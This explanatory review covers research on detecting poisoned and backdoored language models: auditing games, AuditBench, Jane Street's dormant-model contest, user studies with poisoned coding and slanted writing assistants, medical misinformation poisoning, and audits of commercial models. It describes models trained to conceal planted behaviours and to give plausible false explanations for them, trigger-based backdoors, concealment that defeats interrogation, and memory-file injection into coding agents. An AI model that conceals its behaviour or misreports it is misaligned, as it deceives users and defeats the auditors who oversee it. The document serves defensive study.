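A sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to be active on one kind of text. Team 1's only researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features became active. One of them was also active on the planted documents, which revealed the secret. Team 2 began by chatting with the model and listing its odd habits, then found the documents through a similar feature.

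Team 3's method is more relevant to end users because it never used the weights. The team made the model begin its answers as if it were writing private notes about what not to mention, and drew hundreds of samples. Some mentioned reward models and an Oxford study that the planting team had invented. Team 3 was about to search the training data for those words when another search, for the name of an invented person, turned up one of the documents.

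Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours and never found the cause, though it came close. When its members asked the model to rate its sycophancy (tendency to please) from 1 to 10, the average answer was 8.5. Marks and colleagues think the task was possible through the API, since the model describes all 52 preferences to anyone who asks about the Oxford study. But Team 4 didn't know the study existed. It also couldn't rule out that someone had trained each habit into the model, whereas the other teams could see that the training data lacked examples of some habits.

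The contrast between Teams 3 and 4 suggests that the training data mattered more than the weights, but the evidence is weak because it compares two teams in one game with one model. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was still a 1 in 4 chance that it would be Team 4. That team also consisted of researchers from outside Anthropic, so it differed from the others in more than access. And the planted documents stated the secret outright, which probably made the game unrealistically easy for anyone who could search them.

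### A replication with better concealment

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, used the same planted documents to rebuild the model from Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They had an automated interrogator question the model rather than running a second game with blind teams. They also tried two sampling methods from the original study. One makes the model write the user's next message, and the other makes it complete a passage about "the assistant" in the third person.

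In the original model, the first of these tricks revealed something about the supposed preferences in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%, so an investigator would need 249 samples with the first trick or 25 with the second for a 95% chance of seeing a clue. In the replication, both tricks worked well before the concealment training and almost never afterwards. The interrogator's success also fell to nearly zero, even when it was given the secret in advance.

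The concealing model still showed these habits, such as putting needless decimal places in its numbers and recommending films at the end of unrelated answers. A user could therefore have noticed that the model was behaving oddly, but would have had little chance of learning why by talking to it.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an automated investigator so that they could repeat the game thousands of times. They built 56 models from Llama 3.3, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others depend on the subject or the user. For example, one model quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic.

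The team planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on documents that described it or on conversations that demonstrated it. It then trained the model to conceal the behaviour. The milder form of this training used evasive answers, and the stronger form also penalised confessions.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. In all 13 configurations it could write instructions for the target model and hold conversations with it, and in 12 of them it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess described the planted behaviour. The agent made 16 runs on each model with each configuration.

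| Tool | What it does | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | Target continues many raw texts, without any chat format | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | Target writes users' messages in many different settings | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Target completes many answers whose opening words are fixed | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | Agent writes each input itself | 34.5–35.0% |
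| Honesty steering | Changes the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

"Scaffolded" means that another language model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time and the agent received all the results. These tools don't require the weights but, like the BAIT scan, need more control over the input than a customer has in a chat window. The 35.5% for ordinary conversation is closer to what such a customer could achieve, though even that agent could write the model's instructions.

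White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents with milder concealment. They lowered it by about 4 percentage points on models with stronger concealment, partly because the agent spent its time on false leads.

The scoring was generous to the investigator. Every model had a planted behaviour, and nine wrong guesses carried no penalty. AuditBench therefore measures how often an investigator can name a behaviour that is certainly there, but not the false positive rate, which the retailer would need to decide whether its own model is poisoned. However, much stronger models than Haiku 4.5 are now available, and a better agent might need less help with its prompts.

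### Why Team 4 failed and the agents often succeeded

Hidden triggers can't explain Team 4's failure, because its model's odd habits appeared in ordinary answers. In AuditBench, though, behaviours that appeared only under certain conditions could be much harder to find. The agent with no extra tools reliably found flattery and self-promotion, but it rarely found the special treatment of Anthropic researchers. With scaffolded user sampling, it found that treatment in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. When the target model wrote messages as a user, it often claimed to work at Anthropic, so the agent could test for special treatment of the company's employees.

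That result is encouraging for anyone looking for a natural trigger. However, half of the conversations used to plant behaviours by demonstration were examples of the behaviour. Like self-feeding, the method would presumably reveal less after lighter poisoning. None of the 14 behaviours depended on a secret, meaningless phrase, so AuditBench provides no evidence about triggers of that kind.

Concealment and the method of planting mattered even more. Averaged across tools, success was 51.3% on models trained on documents with milder concealment and 22.2% on models trained on conversations with stronger concealment. On the conversation-trained models, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points. These models may be the better guide to backdoors, because an attacker who plants trigger examples is also training the model on demonstrations. But the concealment training required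 an extra stage with many examples of interrogation, and an attacker who can only plant web pages would find that difficult to arrange.

The best evidence that varied prompts help comes from comparing tools with and without scaffolding. Scaffolding raised the success rate of text completion from about 35% to 58%. In two-thirds of the runs without scaffolding, the agent never used the tool. Most of the gain came from models trained on documents. For these models, scaffolded text completion succeeded in over 80% of runs, even after stronger concealment training.

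Detection depends on which prompts are used as well as how many. Petri, an automated tester, ran 106 prepared scenarios on each model and passed summaries to the agent. With the summaries, the agent found a tendency to agree with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But it found a concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 without them, because it relied on the summaries and explored less on its own.

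The simplest explanation may be that the two games had different tasks. An AuditBench agent had to describe one behaviour in ten guesses, while Team 4 had to find the common cause of dozens of behaviours and name nearly all of them. API access is much better suited to the first task. Under AuditBench's standard, noticing the model's odd preference for chocolate might have counted as a success.

AuditBench also includes an accidental example of faulty training data. In some conversations, a target model finished its answer and then wrote the user's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues found this in 20.3% of the 11,060 transcripts they scanned, nearly all from models with stronger concealment training. They then checked the data and found that about 11% of the training pairs for concealment had a user's message where the model's answer should have been. Anyone reading the replies could have noticed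 the problem, but they would have needed the training data to tell that it came from a bug and not an attack. The scan also flagged other strange behaviours, which the team couldn't reliably reproduce in about 17,000 further attempts.

### Comparing a model with its clean twin

An investigator with a clean reference model should have an easier job. In *Who's the Evil Twin?*, Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving human investigators pairs of similar models and asking which one had been trained to misbehave, and how. They ran six rounds, two with image classifiers and four with language models, and gave the investigators hints as they went.

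The investigators needed no hints in the one round that allowed only queries to a language model. They got the model to write in a private "scratchpad", and it revealed its complete hidden instructions. But the planting team had put those instructions in the prompt rather than training them into the model, so the round did not test whether investigators could detect poisoning.

The three rounds with altered language models were harder, although the investigators had the weights of both twins. In one, the planting team had trained a model to offer false cures for incurable diseases. The investigators received a hint to ask for stories about people with cancer. The altered model's stories had more happy endings, but the investigators still didn't work out what it had learned. In another round, the model promoted Tide, a detergent brand, in conversations about laundry. Standard benchmarks showed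 only that one twin made more mistakes in geography. Once the investigators knew roughly which context to try, they found that the model invented companies with Tide in their names.

The last model had lost its knowledge of Harry Potter. The investigators discovered this by comparing how well each twin predicted a list of book titles, but only after a very strong hint. These were small games with one pair of models each, but they suggest that even a clean twin is of limited use to someone who doesn't know which subject to ask about. The subject is obvious for the retailer's slanted washing-machine recommendations, but not for a slant about an unrelated political dispute.

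### Jane Street's dormant models

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street opened a public contest to find backdoors in three large models and a smaller warm-up model. The large ones were altered versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and the warm-up was an altered Qwen model with 7 billion. Entrants could query the large models through an API that also returned internal activations, and they could download all the weights. The original DeepSeek and Qwen models were public, so entrants could compare the altered models with clean ones.

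Jane Street announced the results on 12 May. Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, and the blog post *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* (2026) both give the main findings:

| Model | Trigger | Target behaviour | Entrants who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | First 15 digits of pi | Writes out the golden ratio in English words | About 15 of roughly 100 |
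| Model 1 | A grid of dots and capital Os | Plays the next step of the Game of Life | 3 |
| Model 2 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None in full |
| Model 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None in full |

Many entrants solved the warm-up through its weights. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* (2026) subtracted the original model's weights from the altered ones, multiplied the difference by about 5 and ran the resulting model, which began reciting the golden ratio without any trigger. The entrant then tried other mathematical constants, and a question about the digits of pi produced the same recitation. The trigger was broader than Jane Street had intended, since just mentioning pi often set it off.

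*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* (2026) found the same output without using the weights. The two investigators gave the altered and original models an empty prompt and compared the token probabilities. At each step they kept the tokens that the altered model favoured most strongly relative to the original, and after about 100 tokens several of the resulting strings contained the golden ratio. A developer could do this with an API that returns token probabilities and a clean reference model. However, the investigators already knew the answer from the exaggerated weights. When they tried the method on the large models, it produced encyclopedia-like text in Hebrew, Korean and German that did not help them.

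Model 1's trigger is a starting position in the Game of Life, a simulation in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on its neighbours. *Looking for backdoors* is an entrant's account of spending weeks on prompts and internal activations without success, then turning to the weights on the last day. For each layer, the entrant calculated the main direction in which the weights had changed and listed the vocabulary tokens that best matched it. Tokens such as "O" and ".O" stood out in three early layers. After Google's Gemini suggested what these tokens might mean, the entrant typed in a small grid, and Model 1 counted each cell's neighbours and printed the next position.

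The entrant then ran controls and found that model 2 treated the same grid as a drawing, so the behaviour was specific to model 1. It disappeared when the grid used Xs instead of Os, or when the words "Solve this" came first. The difficulty is in thinking of the format, since a three-by-three grid has only 512 possible positions and testing them all is trivial. The target behaviour is also harmless, so a test for insults, leaked data or unsafe code would have missed it even if a tester had entered the right grid.

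According to Kruger, Jane Street listed this kind of weight analysis among three winning approaches. No entrant's account describes finding model 1's trigger through queries alone. The contest was a somewhat unfair test of querying because the API was slow and had daily limits. But entrants had far more access than an ordinary API customer, and Jane Street had told them that every model contained a backdoor. Even so, nobody fully solved models 2 and 3.

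### False discoveries and how controls exposed them

In March, before the results, Kruger announced solutions to all three large models. The supposed triggers were "Current date: October 2025", "You are Edward Earth" and "You are The Dormant One". The evidence seemed strong, because the models refused to write "I hate you" 100 times unless given these phrases. In the date phrase, other months of 2025 and October of other years had no effect. Another forum user congratulated Kruger on completely solving the challenge.

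All three answers were wrong. Kruger later explained that the models were going along with whatever role or situation the instructions set up, as heavily trained chat models often do. The *Sleeper Agents* paper had inspired the "I hate you" test and made a date trigger seem likely. Kruger's weight analysis of model 1 had turned up many dots and Os, but Kruger discarded them as noise in favour of the word "October". Kruger wrote that the signal was in the discarded data.

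Kruger had stored 5,131 test results. If 1% of prompts led to a striking change by chance, that many tests would produce about 51 apparent discoveries, and an investigator would naturally look for a theory that fitted the best of them.

*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes an equally tempting lead but treats it more cautiously. Model 1 normally wrote a login function that checked a scrambled version of the password, which is safer than comparing plain text. It switched to plain text when its instructions said "Current year: 2025", and returned to the safer method when the year was 2026. Someone who tried only those two years would have seen behaviour very like the date trigger in *Sleeper Agents*.

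Further controls contradicted that theory. The model also wrote the unsafe code when given the years 2020, 2024 or 2030, or the instruction "Hello.", but not when given "bananas". Removing the colon after "year" restored the safer code. Apparently, the model was so close to evenly split between two ways of writing the function that irrelevant details could change which one it chose. A promising lead on model 2 also failed when the same prompt had the same effect on model 1.

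Jane Street reported other common false discoveries. Greeting the models with "hello claude" made them identify themselves as Claude, a known quirk of DeepSeek's models, and model 3 sometimes replied in German. Many entrants also jailbroke the models and mistook the results for a backdoor, a problem that *ToxScreen* also encountered.

Controls don't rule out every false lead. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* found input strings that made each large model endlessly repeat one word ("ODE", "Secret" or "REF"). The search failed to find reliable strings for these words on the original DeepSeek-V3, and it also did worse when the words were swapped between the altered models. But endless repetition of "ODE" has nothing to do with model 1's real behaviour, even though these controls looked like good evidence that each word belonged to a planted backdoor. The repetition may have been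 an unintended side effect of the training.

The easiest of these controls require only a chat window. A customer who thinks that mentioning a rival shop makes the retailer's model hostile can repeat the message, then replace the rival with another shop, and then with something that isn't a shop. If the model is still hostile after the last change, the rival's name was not the trigger.

### Asking the model itself

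A user could also ask a model whether it has a hidden behaviour, since models sometimes describe what they have learned in training. Sheshadri and colleagues reported in March 2026 that, before concealment training, AuditBench's models did so on about 51% of test prompts if they had learned from documents and about 9% if they had learned from conversations. The prompts did not mention the behaviour, though some of the tests also supplied the opening words of the answer.

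The stronger concealment training cut these rates to about 2% and 1%. At a 1% rate, a user would need to ask about 300 questions to be fairly sure of getting at least one confession, and would then have to recognise it among hundreds of denials. The team later retrained the concealing models to fix the bug in their data, and the new versions also rarely confessed.

A model trained to conceal its habits can also give a plausible explanation for them. In the replication of Anthropic's game, Sheshadri and colleagues asked the model why it gave a probability both as a percentage and as odds. Before concealment training, its answer attributed the format to the preferences of reward models and cited the invented Oxford study. Afterwards, its answer described the format as "simply a way of expressing probabilities that I find helpful". A user who knew nothing about the training would have no reason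 to doubt the second answer, and might well find the first less believable.

Confessions can be false too. AuditBench's honesty steering, which was supposed to make models more truthful, often made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. The reported confession rates count only admissions of the planted behaviour, so they don't measure how often models confess to something else, or how often a clean model would confess under the same pressure. Without a false confession rate, a user can't tell how far to trust an admission. Models can be wrong about much simpler facts about themselves. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* reports that all three of Jane Street's large models said OpenAI had created them.

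The gap between 51% and 9% is also a reason to doubt that a poisoned model will disclose its behaviour. The models that did so most often had trained on documents describing their behaviour in plain words, so they had a description to repeat. An attacker who plants a backdoor usually supplies only examples of the trigger and the response, and has no reason to include a description.

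## Studies of whether ordinary users and standard benchmarks notice

The entrants in Jane Street's contest knew that every model contained a backdoor. Ordinary users who ask an assistant for a database query, or for help with a paragraph about social media, have had no such warning and mainly want to finish the task. One laboratory study gave such users a coding assistant with a real backdoor. Most of the other evidence comes from models that researchers deliberately biased by simpler methods.

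### Programmers with a poisoned assistant

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Lee et al., 2023) began with an online survey of 238 people who could program, most of them computer science students. Nearly all had used AI coding tools. Those who distrusted the tools mostly complained about bugs or about code that didn't do what they wanted, and only three people mentioned security. Of those who replied to a follow-up email, 91.9% were unfamiliar with poisoning attacks.

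The team then fine-tuned CodeGen, an open model with 6.1 billion parameters, on insecure code and ran a study with 30 professional developers. Ten used the model as a code generator, which writes a whole snippet from a request in English. Another ten used it as a completion tool, which suggests the next piece of code as they type. The other ten had no AI tool. The developers had an average of ten years' programming experience, and 12 worked mainly in security. The team did not tell the developers about the poisoning.

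The triggers were terms that were hard to avoid in the tasks: "AES.new" for encrypting social security numbers, "sql query" for looking up students in a database, and "subprocess" for running a system command. The poisoned suggestions contained four weaknesses. For encryption, the model suggested a key written into the code and ECB mode, which encrypts identical blocks of data identically and so leaves patterns visible. The other two weaknesses let an outsider inject commands into the database query or the operating system.

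The table shows how many developers had each weakness in their finished code and, in brackets, how many took it from a poisoned suggestion.

| Weakness | Code generator | Completion tool | No AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key written into the code | 10 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (4) | 4 of 9 |
| Weak encryption mode | 8 of 10 (8) | 3 of 10 (3) | 1 of 9 |
| Injection into the database query | 9 of 10 (9) | 8 of 10 (3) | 9 of 10 |
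| Injection into the system command | 7 of 10 (7) | 5 of 10 (3) | 2 of 10 |

Seven of the ten developers with the code generator accepted every poisoned suggestion. Every program in the study passed its functional tests except one, which was written by a developer without an AI tool. Four of the people who used the generator said they weren't confident they understood their code. They had pasted it in and checked that it met the task's requirements. That kind of check can't reveal an encryption key hard-coded in the program, because the encryption still works.

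Three developers rejected or repaired some of the generator's code. One didn't open the tool for the system command task, because they had realised during the database task that starting with it kept them from thinking of other solutions. In the encryption task, the same developer replaced the weak mode but kept the fixed key.

Another developer, a security specialist with only a year's programming experience, kept asking the tool for more secure code. The specialist rewrote the database query so that a user's input could not act as a command, and filtered special characters out of the input to the system command. Oh and colleagues count the filter as a success, although the version they print blocks only two characters and an attacker could still get past it in other ways. The specialist also tried to generate a random key, but ran into errors and accepted the fixed key when time was short.

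The last of the three doubted that the tool worked and said they would otherwise have been happy to use its code. None of these developers cited suspected tampering with the model as a reason. They avoided some of the backdoor's effects without discovering the backdoor.

The study had no group with a clean version of the same assistant, so the differences between the groups combine the effect of poisoning with the effect of having any assistant. An assistant alone may have a substantial effect. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) cites an experiment in which people with an ordinary AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were also more likely to believe their code was secure. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers completed security tasks with and without GitHub Copilot. Although they knew the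 researchers would evaluate security, none of them wrote a fully secure program with or without Copilot, and many didn't realise their programs were insecure.

Insecure code is poor evidence of poisoning. In the study by Oh and colleagues, nine of the ten developers who worked without an AI tool wrote a database query open to injection. A developer who spots the same flaw in a model's suggestion would reasonably assume that the model had learned it from careless programmers.

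Coding agents now write and run whole changes, so developers have less code to read line by line. Recent work has tested whether agents detect malicious content more than whether developers do. In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, Santos de Moura and Güler (2026) planted malicious advice in the project notes that an agent loads at the start of each session. This is an attack on the agent's input, not its training data. They ran Claude Code and OpenCode on 36 programming tasks. The planted notes changed the share of secure results by between −8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern across agents.

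Some agents flagged the notes as an attack but still wrote vulnerable code. A developer who saw that warning might well assume the agent had dealt with the problem. If the bad advice were in the model's weights, the agent would have no suspicious file to flag.

### Writers and voters with a slanted assistant

A slant doesn't break anything, so no failed test or security review reveals it. The experiments in this area made models one-sided with hidden instructions rather than by poisoning training data. They measure whether people notice a slant, whatever its cause, and an always-on slant from poisoned data could look much the same to users.

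In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the US to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About two-thirds had a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested how to continue their text. Hidden instructions made it argue for one side, and independent raters found that 86% of the full sentences it suggested supported that side.

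Afterwards, the team asked these participants whether the suggestions had been balanced and reasonable. When the suggestions matched participants' own opinions, only 10% said they were not. When the suggestions contradicted their opinions, 30% said they were not, but more than half still called them balanced. The assistant also affected what people wrote and thought. Participants given suggestions favourable to social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good. In a later survey, 45% of them said it was good, compared with 35% of the control group.

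These rates of noticing have no baseline, because the control group wrote without an assistant. Some people might call even a neutral assistant unbalanced. If 10% would, there is no evidence that the participants who agreed with the slanted model noticed the slant. The team also sorted participants by their views before the task, but asked about those views only afterwards, when the assistant could already have influenced the answers.

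A follow-up by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others fixed the second problem by measuring opinions weeks in advance. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments with 2,582 participants in total, the first using GPT-3.5 and the second GPT-4. In the first, opinions on standardised testing moved by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, and they moved even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect. Most participants again called the assistant reasonable and balanced.

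In the second experiment, the team warned some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased and told others immediately afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift in participants' opinions. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

Chatbot users have more chance to challenge the model than people accepting suggestions with the tab key. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans chat freely with a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among four services, and could revise their budget after talking to the model. Democrats who talked to the conservative model moved an average of 5.7% of the money out of education and 5.5% into services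 for veterans.

Participants who recognised the bias were influenced about as much as those who didn't. Participants who said they knew more about AI shifted slightly less. The researchers did not randomly assign awareness or knowledge, so these are only correlations, but the result on awareness fits the later experiment, in which warnings failed.

People may also keep using a text even when they can see its faults. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 2,939 people wrote paragraphs about politics with and without AI help. The help made the writers seem more opinionated and more privileged to a separate group of readers. The writers objected to many of these distortions, but even after learning about them, they still preferred the AI-assisted versions. Users who notice a slant may therefore not complain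 about it.

### Medical misinformation and the exams that miss it

In January 2025, Alber and colleagues at New York University published a study in *Nature Medicine* of always-on poisoning with medical misinformation. According to TechSpot, they chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and had GPT-3.5 write convincing false articles about them. They inserted these articles into copies of The Pile, a public collection of training text, replacing 0.5% or 1% of the relevant material in one of the three fields. Models trained on the altered copies gave more harmful answers on both the targeted topics and medical topics the team had not targeted.

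The team then poisoned a smaller share of the training data. Tangermann reports in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* that, for vaccines, replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens increased harmful content by 4.8%. The 2,000 articles needed cost $5 to generate. The evidence for this increase is not strong. Carew, a physician who summarised the study, gives a P value of 0.038, so a difference at least this large would occur about once in 26 attempts if the poison had no effect.

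No reader could notice a rise of that size from a few answers. Suppose a clean model gives harmful answers to 10% of questions about vaccines and the poisoned one to 14.8%. A tester would need about 740 graded answers from each model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and would also need access to the clean model. If the 4.8% is a relative increase, from 10% to about 10.5%, the tester would need over 60,000 graded answers from each.

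The team also tried changing the prompts and giving the poisoned models further instruction training, but neither removed the effect of the poison.

Hospitals that choose a model usually look at its scores on medical benchmarks, which are mostly collections of exam questions. Alber and colleagues tested poisoned models on five benchmarks, and the models scored about as well as clean ones on all five. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that models fine-tuned on poisoned data also scored level with clean models on MedQA, PubMedQA and MedMCQA, three widely used sets of medical questions.

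Standard benchmarks can miss poisoning largely because few of their questions concern the poisoned topic. If 5 of an exam's 1,000 questions concern that topic and the model gets all of them wrong, its score falls by half a percentage point. For a model that gets about 60% right, the choice of questions alone typically moves the score by about 1.5 points in either direction. The multiple-choice format may also hide some of the damage, since a model can pick the right option and still repeat a false claim when it writes freely.

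Benchmarks are even less useful for detecting a backdoor when they don't contain its trigger, although Hughes and colleagues found shifts in TruthfulQA scores when they compared backdoored models with clean counterparts.

*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that health systems cannot rely mainly on benchmark scores to judge a model's safety, and recommends also checking its answers against biomedical databases. Alber and colleagues built such a check using a knowledge graph, a database of relationships such as which drug treats which disease. Their program needs only the model's text. It picks out the medical terms in an answer and checks whether the graph supports the relationship stated there. According to NYU Langone, the researchers' own institution, the program works with any model and runs in nearly real time on consumer hardware.

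The check caught 91.9% of the harmful content. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the check's F1 score, which combines this catch rate with the share of alarms that are correct, was 85.7%. The two figures imply that about 80% of the alarms were correct.

As with the live monitors, that percentage would drop if harmful claims are rarer in ordinary use than in the test. If half of the test material was harmful, the check wrongly flagged about 23% of the harmless half. At that rate, if only 1 claim in 100 were harmful, about one alarm in 25 would be real. A hospital could still use the check to decide which answers a doctor should read first.

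The check also doesn't distinguish planted falsehoods from ones the model made up on its own. This hardly matters for a patient's safety, but it means an alarm doesn't show that anyone poisoned the model. A cluster of false claims about one vaccine from an otherwise reliable model would be a better reason to suspect an attacker.

### What decides whether a person notices

The study by Oh and colleagues gives no sign that a background in security reliably protects developers. With the code generator, the four security specialists accepted 11 of the 16 poisoned weaknesses offered to them, and the six other developers accepted 22 of 24. With the completion tool, specialists did worse than the others, accepting 9 of 16 compared with 4 of 24. These groups are tiny, so the reversal may be due to chance.

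In interviews, most of the specialists already knew about the types of attack involved, but many lacked the specific knowledge the task required, such as which encryption mode to use. Broad expertise may also make people overconfident. In the survey, respondents with security experience trusted AI-written code more than the others did, yet only 20 of all 238 respondents found the flaw in both of two short code samples.

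The developers who did best often drew on outside examples or default settings. Many of those with the completion tool first searched the web and copied examples that already used a safe encryption mode. Four of the developers without an AI tool found the same page, which had both a safe mode and a random key. In the system command task, eight developers without the tool wrote safe code because they left a default setting unchanged. These examples and defaults protected developers who noticed nothing wrong, several of whom were thinking only about getting the code to run.

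A second source protects users only while it is reliable and people still consult it. Most developers who had the code generator used it instead of the web. For a contested political question, there may be no agreed reference, which is one reason an assistant's political slant is harder to detect than a wrong dose.

Checking also takes time, and people weigh that against finishing the task. One security specialist using the completion tool had chosen a safe encryption mode, then hit an unrelated error and accepted the poisoned mode while trying to fix it. The same developer accepted the fixed key because they weren't "up for figuring out the key length". The laboratory setting probably exaggerated this, since time was short and the tasks were not the participants' real work. But *From Preventive to Reactive*, based on interviews and observed coding sessions with 15 professional engineers,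 suggests that AI tools lead engineers to think about security when they review code rather than when they write it. By then the code already runs, and a busy reviewer has less reason to look closely.

Users can notice immediately obvious errors, such as gibberish, without this effort. But a weak encryption mode may show no symptoms until someone exploits it, and bad medical advice may take weeks to cause harm, by which time the patient may not connect the harm to the answer. If the retailer's model steers a customer towards one brand of washing machine, the machine will probably work, so the customer may have no reason to suspect the model.

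## Audits of commercial models for signs of poisoned training data

Someone looking at one program or one product recommendation is unlikely to notice that a model misbehaves slightly too often, but a tester who sends thousands of prompts can measure how often it does. Several groups have tested commercial models this way without access to the training data, and have found scam addresses, politically skewed code and Russian propaganda. Tracing these outputs to their source has been harder than finding them.

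If a retailer's chat model sends a customer to a scammer's website to pay a delivery fee, the customer can't tell from the reply alone whether the training data was poisoned. An attacker may have planted the address in the training data for the model to repeat. But the model may instead have learned it from a scam page aimed only at human readers, or taken it from a web search or the system prompt (the retailer's hidden instructions). It may also have generated the address itself, based on what it learned about how payment addresses look.

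### Scam addresses in generated code

Chen, Saba and colleagues (2025), in *Scam2Prompt*, which first appeared under the title *Poisoned at Scale*, tested whether models put known scam addresses into code. They proceeded as follows:

1. From two public lists of scam sites, they collected 28,570 pages that were still readable.
2. A language model read each page and wrote programming requests that the page's content could help answer.
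3. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3) wrote code for each request, without web search.
4. Three scam detectors checked every web address in the code. A program counted as malicious if any detector flagged an address.

The team sent over 265,000 requests and got back about a million programs. On average, 4.24% were malicious, with rates from 3.2% to 5.9% depending on which models wrote the request and the code.

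A programmer should not expect this rate in ordinary work, because the team had told the request-writing model to use several of a page's keywords so that the request would lead a model to that page. Of the 3,150 requests for which all four models wrote malicious code, 1,991 mentioned a known scam address or domain. If a model copies an address from the request, that is not evidence about its training data.

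The follow-up test deals with this problem better. Chen and colleagues selected 1,377 requests on which all four models had failed, checked by hand that they were normal programming requests, and gave them to seven models released in 2025. Only 342 of the requests mentioned a scam site.

| Model | Malicious code, all requests | Malicious code, requests naming no scam site | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
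| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 13.8% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 35.7% | 8.4% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 43.7% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 45.2% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 45.6% | 47.0% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1 | 47.3% | 48.8% | 0.9% |

The rates hardly change when the requests that name a scam site are left out, so copying from the request cannot explain them. They are high because Chen and colleagues chose requests that had already led four models to produce malicious programs, so they call them stress-test rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate is low largely because it refused requests. Of the programs it completed, 22.3% were malicious, close to GPT-5's 24.7%.

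The addresses probably came from text that all the developers had collected. The four models in the first test, which came from three companies, had 2,029 malicious domains in common, nearly 60% of the average model's total. Some of that overlap must come from requests that named the domain. Models can also guess plausible addresses, which a scammer might register later. Registration dates would help identify these guesses, since a model can't have learned a domain that did not exist when its training data ended. The main comparison was between models. It included no matching set of requests built from legitimate pages to show how often the detectors flag harmless addresses.

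Even if every address came from the training data, the scammers may not have been trying to influence models. Scam pages attract human victims, and ordinary web crawls collect them too. The code is just as harmful to the programmer who runs it, and one user lost about $2,500 this way.

A programmer can catch many of these addresses by looking them up. General safety filters are a poor substitute, because the code looks normal apart from where it sends the data. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of the roughly 3,450 malicious programs that Chen and colleagues gave it, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 8.4%. But a look-up can miss new scams. The maintainers of one blocklist added 62 domains only after the team found them in the models' code and reported them.

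### Political words and insecure code

Unlike a scam address, which is suspicious on its own, a small rise in programming errors is visible only against a baseline. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, describes a test that made such a comparison on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with public weights. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks and varied one line of the system prompt that stated who the code was for, a detail irrelevant to the task. The line might mention a financial institution in Tibet, a cybersecurity company in Taiwan or a large American retailer, or name nobody.

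With 121 versions of the line and five attempts at each task, each model tested received 30,250 prompts. A second language model graded the code for security, and its ratings of whether code was vulnerable matched a human grader's in 91% of a sample of 85 replies.

With no added wording in the prompt, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's code was vulnerable. The share rose to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but the difference is about 8 percentage points.

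Each version of the line received only 250 replies. If the baseline also came from 250 replies, a gap this large would appear by chance about 3% of the time, so three or four such gaps would be unsurprising among 120 versions. The Tibet result alone is therefore weak evidence. The evidence is stronger because CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code when the line mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, and chance gaps would be no more likely for politically sensitive subjects than for others. But CrowdStrike reports few of the individual rates, so readers can't check how much the neutral wordings changed the result.

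A programmer in Tibet would not notice the effect, because detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2% with 80% probability takes about 400 graded programs with the wording and 400 without it. The model's refusals are much easier to spot. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, so a user who makes five attempts has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one refusal. Western models almost always wrote the code.

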